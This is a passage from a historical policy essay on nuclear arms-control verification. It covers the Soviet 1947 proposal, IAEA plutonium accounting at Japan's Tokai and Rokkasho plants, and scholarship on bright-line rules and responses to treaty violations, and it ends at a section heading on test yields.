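On 11 June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a fuller scheme. States would keep and run their own atomic plants, and an international control commission would check accounts and periodically inspect the declared plants. According to the summary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947), the scheme also provided for investigations if the ban on weapons was violated.

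This was a real change from July 1946, when Gromyko had said that the inspection Baruch proposed could not be reconciled with sovereignty. It was also close to the system the consultants had considered first and rejected, but with weaker inspection. The Americans thought it was mostly bookkeeping. The majority complained that it virtually ignored undeclared plants. That may be slightly unfair, since it provided for investigations, but investigations that begin only after there is evidence of a bomb will usually start too late.

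In May 1948 the Commission reported that it had reached an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution to approve the three reports. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had exploded its own bomb.

### Which objections concerned detection

Few of these objections challenged the central argument of 1946. Gromyko objected to the proposed terms on who would own the plants, who would vote, who would disarm first and what foreign inspectors would see. He did not claim that an unauthorised enrichment plant would be hard to recognise as a violation. A government can accept that the system would make violations clear and still reject it because of its terms.

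Most of the objections about detection came from the plan's supporters. Searls, Conant and Groves raised theirs before the talks, and others came later from the majority's own findings on secret work. These objections undermine the consultants' hope that ownership would leave little for inspectors to do, but they do not refute the claim that it makes violations easier to judge.

However, the powers that made secret plants easier to find, such as aerial surveys and access to military bases, were also among those the Soviet Union had most reason to resent. At one meeting Hancock, a member of Baruch's team, said he preferred more inspection to international ownership, and Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept that. The Soviet Union ultimately rejected both international ownership and any inspection strong enough to replace it.

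Wu blamed the United States for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. The criticism is reasonable, but better diplomacy might not have produced an agreement. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an archive collection on the Soviet response, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking that an agreement was possible or even desirable. If they wanted a bomb whatever the terms, no arrangement of votes and stages would have secured an agreement.

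The Soviet and American positions later moved somewhat closer. *Disarmament and Atomic Control* (Freeman and Yaker, 1958) reports that in 1952 the Soviet Union accepted continuing inspection, provided it did not interfere in domestic affairs, and the Americans stopped insisting that states give up the veto. But by 1957, Freeman and Yaker wrote, the arms race, nuclear stockpiles and mutual distrust had made plans for international ownership obsolete. Stockpiles are a particular problem for the argument that a monopoly makes violations clear. An illegal mine or reactor is a sign that somebody is making new material, but a state that already has enough material for several bombs can hide it without opening a mine or reactor.

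## Inspecting national nuclear plants, 1957 to the 1990s

The inspection system that governments set up looks more like the Soviet proposal of 1947 than the American plan of 1946. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, and governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and accept safeguards, the accounting, measurement and inspection that the IAEA uses to try to detect diversion (the removal of material from a permitted use). The treaty does not forbid these states to own enrichment plants, or reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel.

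In *A forerunner of the NPT?*, Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had advised the French delegation in the talks of the 1940s, called the majority's planned agency "somewhat Utopian". He thought the Soviet control commission would have done much the same job as the IAEA.

The IAEA has therefore spent decades on a task that the consultants judged hopeless. The task is hardest at plants that handle nuclear material in bulk. A power reactor holds its fuel in sealed rods, which inspectors can count. Workers at a reprocessing plant chop up the rods and dissolve them in acid, which leaves the plutonium in a liquid that flows through pipes and tanks. Inspectors then have to measure the plutonium, and every measurement has some error.

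### The books of a large plant

The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that this figure is larger than the amount that ends up in the weapon because it allows for losses in manufacture. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued that the figure should be about one-eighth as large.

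Detection also has to come soon enough for other states to act. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month. For plutonium still in used fuel, it allows about three months, because a state would first have to extract the plutonium.

Inspectors look for a loss with the material balance that the Commission's majority had not trusted in 1946:

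material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In a perfectly measured plant, the result would be zero unless somebody had taken something. In a real plant it is almost never zero.

In the 1980s Japan decided to build a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho for 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Such fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so the plant would handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If the typical measurement error is 1 per cent, the plant's records would often be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody had diverted any plutonium.

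If inspectors accept a false alarm at an honest plant in one year out of twenty, and the errors follow a bell curve, they can raise the alarm only when the books show more than about 132 kilograms missing. A state that took 8 kilograms would increase the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6. For the inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the theft from the books, the state would have to take around 263 kilograms, enough for more than thirty bombs.

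Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised this problem in a 1990 paper, which the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls seminal. The Center concluded that the IAEA should not neglect basic accounting at declared plants while pursuing broader methods.

### The shortfall at Tokai

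Japan already had a smaller reprocessing plant at Tokai, which could handle around 100 tonnes a year. In January 2003 the government announced that since 1977 the plant had extracted 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the shortfall was enough for 25 bombs. It was only about 3 per cent of the 6,890 kilograms that the plant had extracted.

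The figure was a shipper/receiver difference, which is distinct from material unaccounted for. Nobody measures the plutonium in a fuel rod when it leaves the power station. The operator estimates it with a computer model of the reactor, and the first real measurement comes after the reprocessing plant has dissolved the fuel. According to MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a paper by the Japanese science ministry, a working group of Japanese officials, the operator and the IAEA had traced most of the gap to four causes:

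- errors in the reactor models;
- plutonium left on the metal casings of the fuel, which the plant had underestimated;
- radioactive decay while the fuel was in storage;
- filters that clean the solution before the first measurement.

In April the ministry cut the shortfall to 59 kilograms, blamed a computational error for the earlier figure and ruled out any removal of plutonium, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The revised shortfall was less than 1 per cent of what the plant had extracted, but more than seven significant quantities.

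The innocent explanation is very probably right. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA's director general remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. But the IAEA also accepted that the plant had not adequately measured the plutonium it sent to waste storage, and it did not agree with Japan on random sampling of the waste tanks until 1996, nineteen years after inspections began. For most of that time, the accounts alone could not have shown whether plutonium had gone into the waste or to a weapons workshop.

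Something similar happened at another plant in Tokai, which made plutonium fuel. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* (1994) reported that critics had learned that year that 70 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for, and that the Nuclear Control Institute, an American pressure group, had asked the State Department to seek the plant's closure. Officials replied that the plutonium had settled as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line," a spokesman said, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994).

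### Seals, cameras and monthly balances

The IAEA supplemented accounting records with containment and surveillance. Containment uses walls and seals to show whether anyone has opened a route for removing material, and surveillance uses cameras and instruments to record what happens when no inspector is present. These measures matter most before the fuel is dissolved, when the amount of plutonium is only an estimate but inspectors can still count the rods. At Tokai the IAEA also kept one inspector on each of three shifts while the plant was running, and sent more for a monthly stock check. That is far fewer than the consultants' figure of 300 inspectors for one enrichment plant, although those inspectors would have had wider duties.

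The monthly check was part of a move to shorter accounting periods. When checks are more frequent, less plutonium passes through the plant between them, so the same percentage error represents fewer kilograms. In the 800-tonne example, about 667 kilograms pass through each month, and 1 per cent of that is under 7 kilograms. The table gives the chance of an alarm at each check, assuming that errors in different months are independent and that inspectors again accept a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

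| Accounting period | Nothing taken | 8 kg taken in one month | 8 kg taken evenly over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| One month | 5% | 33% in that month | 6% |

Monthly balances make a sudden theft much easier to notice but do little to reveal a slow one. They also produce more false alarms, since an honest plant that faces twelve checks a year has a 46 per cent chance of failing at least one. Inspectors can look for a slow theft by adding the months together, which works if the errors are random and partly cancel. But if a scale always reads 1 per cent low, the errors add up, and the total for the year is again 80 kilograms.

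In practice, inspectors may not know how large the measurement errors are. According to Ehinger and Johnson's *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (2009), a history written for the U.S. Department of Energy, Tokai's operator had no reliable figures for the uncertainty of its measurements. Without such figures, inspectors cannot say how large a gap in the material balance should worry them. The IAEA began studying near-real-time accounting, which works out these balances soon after each check, at Tokai in 1978 but did not introduce it until 1991. Even then, the results regularly needed interpretation.

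Ehinger and Johnson also support the consultants' fear that inspectors would not know a plant as well as its operators did. At West Valley in New York, where the IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and wrote down the readings. An improvement plan for Tokai, begun in 1987, showed that the IAEA did not understand the plant's operations well enough and had played almost no part in designing it. Operators often withheld details of the process as trade secrets. At a small German plant in Karlsruhe, the IAEA discovered that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them, so the accounts left out particles of undissolved fuel.

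### Close to a bomb within the rules

In a 1976 article in the magazine Foreign Policy, *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules*, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that the main danger lay in material that was properly accounted for, so better accounting would not have satisfied him.

A state could lawfully separate plutonium for reactor fuel and store it. Its scientists could also design a bomb and test the non-nuclear parts, since agreements on nuclear cooperation did not prevent that. Wohlstetter estimated that turning the stored plutonium into metal would take no more than a week in a small laboratory. Until that week, the state would have diverted nothing, and inspectors could truthfully report that every kilogram was in place. The state could also put off deciding whether to build a bomb until then.

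He compared such a state with the United States in the spring of 1947, when American bombs were stored in pieces in crates and the country had no skilled team to assemble them. Without breaking any agreement, a state could now come closer to having a plutonium bomb than the United States was then.

A country's legal stock of plutonium can be much larger than a gap in its accounts, as Japan's was. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2003)*, published by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, reports that by March 2004 Japan had extracted 5 tonnes of fissile plutonium (the kinds of plutonium atom that split most readily) at Tokai and another 27 tonnes abroad. The total is more than 150 times the shortfall that made the news in 2003. Some of it was outside Japan, and the figures don't show whether Japan wanted a bomb.

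India had already exploited looser rules. It used its own uranium in a research reactor supplied by Canada to make the plutonium for a 1974 explosion that it called peaceful. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977), a study for the U.S. Congress, said that using Indian uranium was presumably a legal way around the safeguards in the agreement with Canada.

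Wohlstetter wanted to make holding readily usable bomb material a violation in itself, even if all of it was accounted for. He thought better inspection would be useful only with that change. This revived the bright-line rule of 1946, but he did not want to restore the whole 1946 plan. He would consider an international centre for enriching uranium to the low levels that power stations need. He opposed an international centre for separating plutonium, because countries that received the plutonium would be as close to a bomb as if they had made it themselves.

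His objection also weakens the 1946 plan. The consultants had counted on a state needing a year or more to become seriously armed after seizing the Authority's plants and stockpiles, but a state that had prepared the other parts of a bomb in advance might have its first bomb within weeks.

Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Henry Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, hold a later version of the 1946 view. They would allow ordinary power reactors under inspection but keep enrichment and reprocessing out of the hands of states that have no bomb. The Center described the bulk plants as much more dangerous than power reactors alone, but it also thought analysts had been too ready to dismiss the risk of secret reprocessing or enrichment (Nonproliferation Policy Education Center 2004). The same serious qualification applied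 to denatured fuel in 1946.

The 1946 ban would have applied to every state, but the later version lets states with bombs keep their plants. That rule is clear but unequal, so governments without bombs have an obvious reason to resist it.

### The case for safeguards

Defenders of safeguards can accept the arithmetic but argue that it doesn't settle the matter, because a thief has to remove the plutonium from a shielded building as well as hide the loss in the accounts. At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied readings from recorders on 25 tanks and used them several times to resolve discrepancies. Ehinger and Johnson thought that falsifying so many records consistently would have taken an operator great effort. At Rokkasho, the IAEA identified almost 100 tanks that mattered for safeguards, took part in calibrating them and recorded the pipework with lasers before the operator sealed the cells.

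The IAEA could not check everything at Rokkasho, and it sometimes lost track of what it had already verified. Still, joining the project early helped, because tests before start-up revealed that air bubbles were distorting the readings of the plant's most important measuring tank. The operator had to cut away the metal sheaths that trapped the bubbles. Ehinger and Johnson expected safeguards at the plant to succeed.

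Defenders can also answer Wohlstetter on the last step. If a state takes plutonium from a store with seals and cameras on it, inspectors will find out, and the evidence will probably be clear. He would reply that they would find out too late, and the IAEA's own goal of detecting a diversion of separated plutonium within a month seems to support him.

After the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991, the IAEA began looking beyond declared plants. Since 2001 it has put more weight on judging a state as a whole, though the IAEA (2014) told its members that accounting for material and checking it on site would stay at the core. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA concluded that the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan remained in peaceful use that year. But all three countries have nuclear weapons,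 which they made outside those safeguards.

### What an international owner would change

The record supports the consultants on one important point, since the books alone cannot show that a state has taken nothing from a large bulk plant. But it is more favorable to inspection than they were. Small teams of inspectors worked inside national plants for years, Japan and its operators helped them a good deal, and puzzling gaps were eventually explained.

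However, this sample is small and drawn from friendly states. The experience comes mainly from Karlsruhe and Tokai, because the big American, French, British and Soviet plants that served weapons programmes were outside the system. West Germany and Japan were allies of the United States and relied on its protection, so they were not the rivals that the consultants had in mind. If a state had quietly taken 8 kilograms from a large plant, its books might look like an honest state's, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that it never happened.

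Nobody has tried international ownership at scale, but some of its effects are predictable. An international owner would have the same trouble measuring plutonium, because dust would still settle in the glove boxes. It would know the plant's design from the start, and Ehinger and Johnson considered the importance of knowing the design early the most valuable lesson of Tokai. A gap in the plutonium accounts would no longer be direct evidence against a government, although a government could still have recruited someone on the staff.

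An international owner might still miss a small secret reactor. The Office of Technology Assessment's study described a graphite reactor that a developing country could build from published designs. It would make 9 or 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, and there was "at least a fair chance" of hiding it for several years. But a reactor large enough to make plutonium for ten or twenty bombs a year could not be kept secret.

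## Clear lines and the response to violations, from 1960

The consultants of 1946 seem to have assumed that governments would be more willing to act on a clear violation. Several strategists examined that assumption from 1960 onwards, and later violations of arms agreements provide some evidence about it.

### Why rivals settle on zero

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can often coordinate without talking if one option stands out. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two hadn't agreed on a place or time. Many chose the information desk at Grand Central Station at noon. Each person expected the other to think of the desk, even though it isn't an especially good place to meet.

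Countries at war have a similar problem. Both may prefer a limited war to an unlimited one, but they can hardly negotiate the limits, so each looks for a line at which the other will expect it to stop. Schelling's example, reproduced in the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, was poison gas. "Some gas" raises questions of how much, where and under what circumstances. The two sides might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer or more sensible, but "no gas" was the rule that each side could expect the other to think of.

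A number such as 150 lacks this advantage. Everybody can recognise going from no missiles to one as a change of kind. But if two rivals agree to keep no more than 150 missiles each and one builds 160, the other may wonder whether 160 matters, and if it doesn't, why 170 would. Nothing is special about 150 except that the two sides agreed to it. After 1991 the United Nations limited the range of Iraq's missiles to 150 kilometres, and when Iraq's al-Samoud missile later exceeded that limit modestly, there was room to argue about how much it mattered.

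Schelling similarly argued that the smallest nuclear weapons need not do more damage than a very large conventional raid, but that people regard them as different, and this shared belief helps keep them out of use. An appendix to his book rested on the premise that nobody had used atomic weapons since Nagasaki, and in the preface to a later edition, Schelling (1980) was thankful that this was still true.

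A line can be conspicuous even when it is hard to see whether anyone has crossed it. In the Second World War, armies could see whether the enemy was using gas, but Germany made thousands of tonnes of nerve agent without the Allies knowing. The rule that held covered only use. Schelling also thought that only the threat of reciprocal use enforced it. Japan's conduct fits this, since it used gas in China, which could not reply in kind. So both sides could recognise "no gas" as the place to stop, but they kept to it because they feared retaliation.

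### What happens after detection

Fred Iklé returned to the consequences of cheating in "After Detection—What?", published in Foreign Affairs in January 1961, when most of the debate on arms control was about how to detect violations. As Roberts recounts it, Iklé argued that a violator will plan for the consequences of detection as carefully as it plans its concealment. It may discourage the injured side from reacting, find a way around the reaction, or put up with it.

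Iklé expected governments to be slow to react. The injured country may consider its long-term policies more important than answering one violation, and the world public soon forgets violations. International organizations can help sustain the will to punish, but a violator can exploit their weaknesses. Iklé thought economic and political penalties would work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones, and would probably fail without military measures.

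Iklé divided military responses to violations into two kinds. Restorative measures return the injured side to the position it would have been in without the treaty, for example by building the weapons it had given up. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé argued that restoration alone is a weak deterrent, because a violator that escapes detection gains an advantage and one that is caught is no worse off than if it had complied.

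Suppose, for illustration, that successful cheating is worth 10 to a state, and that inspectors catch nine cheats in ten. If other states respond to every detected case by restoring the balance, a caught cheat ends up with 0, and cheating is still worth 1 on average. Suppose instead that other states impose a loss of 5, but act in only a fraction *p* of the detected cases, and that the cheat keeps its 10 in the others. Cheating is then worth 10 − 13.5*p* on average, so they have to act in about three out of four detected cases to deter it. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, cheating is worth 10 − 7.5*p*, and a loss of 5 is too small to deter it even if other states act in every detected case.

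A bright-line rule might raise *p* by leaving governments fewer excuses. But the gain may not be worth much if the rule also makes violations harder to find, because inspectors leave when the lawful plants close.

Punishing a violator also burdens the states that do it, however clear the violation is. Iklé thought these states must be visibly ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

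### One forbidden missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so even one was a violation. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended in 2001 under the treaty's terms.

In July 2014 the American government publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, and in late 2017 it identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, which would make it lawful.

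The treaty banned the missiles entirely, but it defined them by range, which an observer cannot determine by looking at a missile. According to American intelligence, Russia tested the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then below 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Each test might therefore have passed as lawful on its own, and to show a violation an observer had to establish that both involved the same missile. Russia also accused the United States of violations, including having missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles.

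The response was slow. The United States put trade restrictions on two Russian companies in 2017. NATO governments endorsed the accusation in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019, five years after first making its case in public. Within three weeks it tested its own ground-launched cruise missile. Russia kept its missile, and the response was, in Iklé's terms, mainly restoration.

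The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on other states' violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. Five years of complaints fit this account fairly well. But governments may have good reason to hesitate, because leaving a treaty also gives up its benefits. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits the INF Treaty and other treaties since abandoned with making East-West competition more stable and predictable.

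The eventual U.S. withdrawal is also weak evidence that a clear line prompts a response to violations, because the Trump administration might have wanted to leave the treaty even if Russia had complied. Besides Russia's violation, it complained that China, which had never signed the treaty, was free to build such missiles.

### Poison gas in Syria

In August 2012 President Obama said that his view of the Syrian civil war would change if he saw "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used. Like "some gas", that line doesn't specify how much is too much. In June 2013 the White House concluded that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, and promised the rebels more support.

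On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin struck suburbs of Damascus and killed at least several hundred people. UN inspectors were already in the city and soon confirmed that sarin had been used, but their mandate did not let them say who had fired the rockets. Syria and Russia blamed the rebels. The attack clearly broke the long-standing rule against gas, but governments could still argue about who was responsible.

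Britain's House of Commons voted against military action eight days after the attack. Obama then asked for approval from Congress, which never voted. Schelling had observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that nations sometimes bluff, and sometimes make sincere threats and then change their minds.

The threat still led Russia to propose that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty that bans them and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. A few days of bombing would probably have destroyed much less. But in April 2017 Syrian aircraft attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin, which meant the government had either kept some or made more. The attack killed around 90 people, far fewer than the 2013 attack, and within three days the United States had fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base.

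The clarity of the violation cannot explain why the responses in 2013 and 2017 differed. Both attacks used sarin, both killed civilians, and Syria denied both. In 2013 many people feared being drawn into a war. By 2017 there was a different president, and he ordered a small strike that he could present as complete in itself.

Two cases can't settle whether clearer violations bring firmer responses, especially since the rule was quite clear in both. Murky violations are a more useful comparison, and they give some support for clear lines. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, known as "Yellow Rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts writes that its failure to persuade led many allied governments to conclude that they could not trust the United States to keep its evidence straight. He adds that others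 must sometimes find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to join in a punishment. This excuse is harder to use when a violation is clear, though Russia used a similar one in 2013.

Roberts also pointed out that cheating may not endanger most of the states in a treaty. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. If Roberts is right, governments may respond according to the danger they face, and even a clear violation may bring only protests from distant states.

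### Choosing among red lines

Governments that threaten force or sanctions against a state seeking a bomb must decide which step will trigger them. Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, observed that scholars had written almost nothing about the trade-offs between possible lines, such as enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. They asked which weaknesses in each line a state could exploit to advance its programme while limiting the punishment.

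A line drawn at enrichment gives the most warning, but it forbids something that power stations need, so a state can plausibly defend crossing it. A line drawn at building a weapon leaves no such defence, but the work needs only a small workshop, and a state can bring every part close to completion without assembling them. A nuclear test is the hardest of the three to deny, but a state may never test, and if it does, it already has the bomb and is much more dangerous to punish.

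Moving the line earlier therefore gives other states more time to respond, but it also gives the accused state a better excuse. The 1946 plan dealt with the excuse by forbidding every state to enrich uranium and offering fuel from the Authority instead. A red line that one government draws against another leaves the excuse in place, because the accused state can ask why its neighbours may enrich.

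Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, was more sceptical, arguing that Cold War debates about loopholes and force levels paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union wanted, and that early efforts on Iran also focused too much on where to draw a red line. A government that wants only the option of a bomb may respect a line for decades, while one determined to have a bomb will look for a way around it. This is a reasonable objection to relying on the line alone, but inspectors can observe centrifuges much more easily than intentions.

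### Telling the uses apart

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), asked when states manage to agree on arms control at all. They considered a technology's distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and its integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is poor, and a close look reveals more about other things, such as unrelated weapons or trade secrets, when integration is high.

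Long-range weapons and space rockets became easier to tell apart between 1964 and the early 1970s. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet weapons. The Americans wanted inspectors at both kinds of site, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s weapons sat in hardened silos, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits.

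Peaceful spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. Three rounds of talks failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections might disclose too much information.

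Vaynman and Volpe coded 29 episodes covering 24 technologies. The last column of the table uses their scheme to assess whether also forbidding civilian use would help, a question they did not ask.

| Can observers tell the uses apart? | Integration | Examples | What states agreed | Would forbidding civilian use help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | Long-range rockets after 1970 | Limits with various kinds of monitoring | Little need |
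| Yes | High | Warships, aircraft, tanks | Limits checked from outside or by restricted inspection | Little need, and a high cost |
| No | Low | Nuclear technology | Treaty with intrusive inspection | Yes, at a bearable cost |
| No | High | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970 | Almost nothing | Yes, but at a very high cost |

The case for a total ban is therefore strongest for a technology like enrichment, where civilian and military uses look alike and losing the civilian use would affect few people. States nevertheless chose inspection when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vaynman and Volpe explain that inspectors at a civilian nuclear plant learn little about the country's military forces. In 1967, West Germany worried about industrial espionage by Soviet inspectors, but not about wider military secrets.

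Their evidence has limits. The scholars who proposed the theory also did the coding, and they found strong support for it in most of the episodes. They measured how well observers can tell weapons from civilian goods, whereas with the 9M729 the Americans had to tell a forbidden missile from permitted ones.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military uses of artificial intelligence to fall in the last row. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of possession, although states would then respond only after the harm. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is a little more hopeful about computing power. A large training cluster draws power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply of chips, so it is easier for outsiders to find than a program. But the same cluster may serve commercial products and military projects, so frontier training is about as hard to classify as most software,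 and a monitor who checks one use may learn about the others.

### When inspectors can also spy

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set out the problem of revealing inspections in a formal model. A state may arm in secret, and a rival offers it benefits for not doing so. Leaving out the model's discount for delay, the state keeps the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit the state stands to lose, G is its gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

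In a hypothetical case where λ is 0.2, S is 10 and k is 1, monitoring has to catch at least 63 per cent of attempts if G is 40, but only 13 per cent if G is 20. Coe and Vaynman use this relationship to compare two agreements with a state that is skilled in nuclear technology. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few extra warheads matter less to a state that already has a hundred. So although zero is the most conspicuous limit, as Schelling argued, it is also one of the most demanding to verify.

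Monitoring also has an upper limit, because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may learn where to aim an attack. If the access needed for 63 per cent detection lets the rival gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal, no agreement is possible.

The negotiators of the INF Treaty ran into this limit. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks the Americans suggested access to one missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the forbidden type without revealing details of other missiles. Both sides knew this would miss some violations, but Coe and Vaynman think it provided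 enough transparency to support the treaty.

Battleships had been easier to limit. They took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval powers of the 1920s limited them without inspections. Armies and air forces were harder to limit, partly because a factory that made commercial aircraft could soon make bombers. Britain opposed inspection because it did not want France to find out how poorly defended Britain was.

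In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman consider a ban on making any motor vehicles, civilian or military. Such a ban would slow down a state that wanted to build tanks, and any vehicle factory a spy found would be evidence of a violation. In the example above, halving λ to 0.1 reduces the necessary detection rate from 63 per cent to about 22 per cent, which states might achieve without inspectors. This applies the argument of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* to vehicles. The obvious objection is that a country without vehicles would be much poorer. Coe and Vaynman leave such bans outside their model and say they need further research.

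An international monopoly could reduce that loss if it supplied the civilian benefits itself. This is fairly easy to imagine for uranium fuel, since a power station needs the fuel but not the enrichment plant. A single supplier would probably work less well for a technology that thousands of firms adapt to their own purposes, and governments would have a stronger reason to want their own plants.

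## Limits on nuclear test size, 1963 to 1990

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began formal talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests in October 1958. In 1963 they settled for a ban on testing everywhere except underground, and in 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit the size of underground tests. Proving a violation of the 1963 agreement meant showing that a forbidden explosion had happened. The 1974 agreement allowed most explosions, so an accuser had to show that one was too big.

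### Three inspections or seven

Underground tests made a complete ban hard to verify. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion, but seismologists could not always tell it from an earthquake. An on-site inspection might settle a doubtful case, but the inspectors might also see things unrelated to testing.

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. If a year had 50 unexplained tremors and one was a secret test, inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 6 per cent chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 14 per cent chance with seven. Either number would therefore have been useful mainly if seismologists could choose the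 sites well. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so a compromise on five might not have produced an agreement.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left out underground tests. Other states can detect explosions in these places from a distance. Satellites can pick up the flash of an explosion in the air, and water carries sound very well. Any nuclear explosion there is a violation, whatever its size.

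The clause on underground tests was less clear. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a state may test underground only if the radioactive debris stays within its borders. Each superpower later accused the other of letting debris escape. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) called such a leak a technical violation if the treaty's purpose is arms control, but a material one if its purpose is to protect the environment. The treaty did not reduce the number of tests, because the superpowers continued testing underground.

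### The 150-kiloton limit

By 1974 the American and Soviet governments wanted a new agreement to keep their relations improving. Timerbaev recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the two delegations had to draft a treaty with a blank space for the size limit, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev would fill in at their summit.

The United States and the Soviet Union set the limit at 150 kilotons, the explosive power of 150,000 tons of TNT and more than eleven times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries had often tested larger devices in the 1960s. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the limit was militarily important because it stopped them from testing warheads in the megaton range. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to each explosion for peaceful purposes. Neither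 country ratified the treaties at the time, but in 1976 each said it would observe the 150-kiloton limit.

Tests near the 150-kiloton limit were easy to find and identify. In July 1985 instruments in Norway recorded a quarter-kiloton explosion, 1/600 of the limit, in Kazakhstan, 3,800 kilometres away. The signal was about 30 times stronger than the background noise. The Office of Technology Assessment also saw no credible way to hide an explosion above 10 kilotons. But deciding whether a large test broke the limit depended on measuring its size.

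The negotiators knew that even an honest state might accidentally exceed a numerical limit, because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly. They agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, although either side could ask for consultations about them. The words "slight" and "unintended" added a standard to an otherwise bright-line rule.

### From a tremor to a yield

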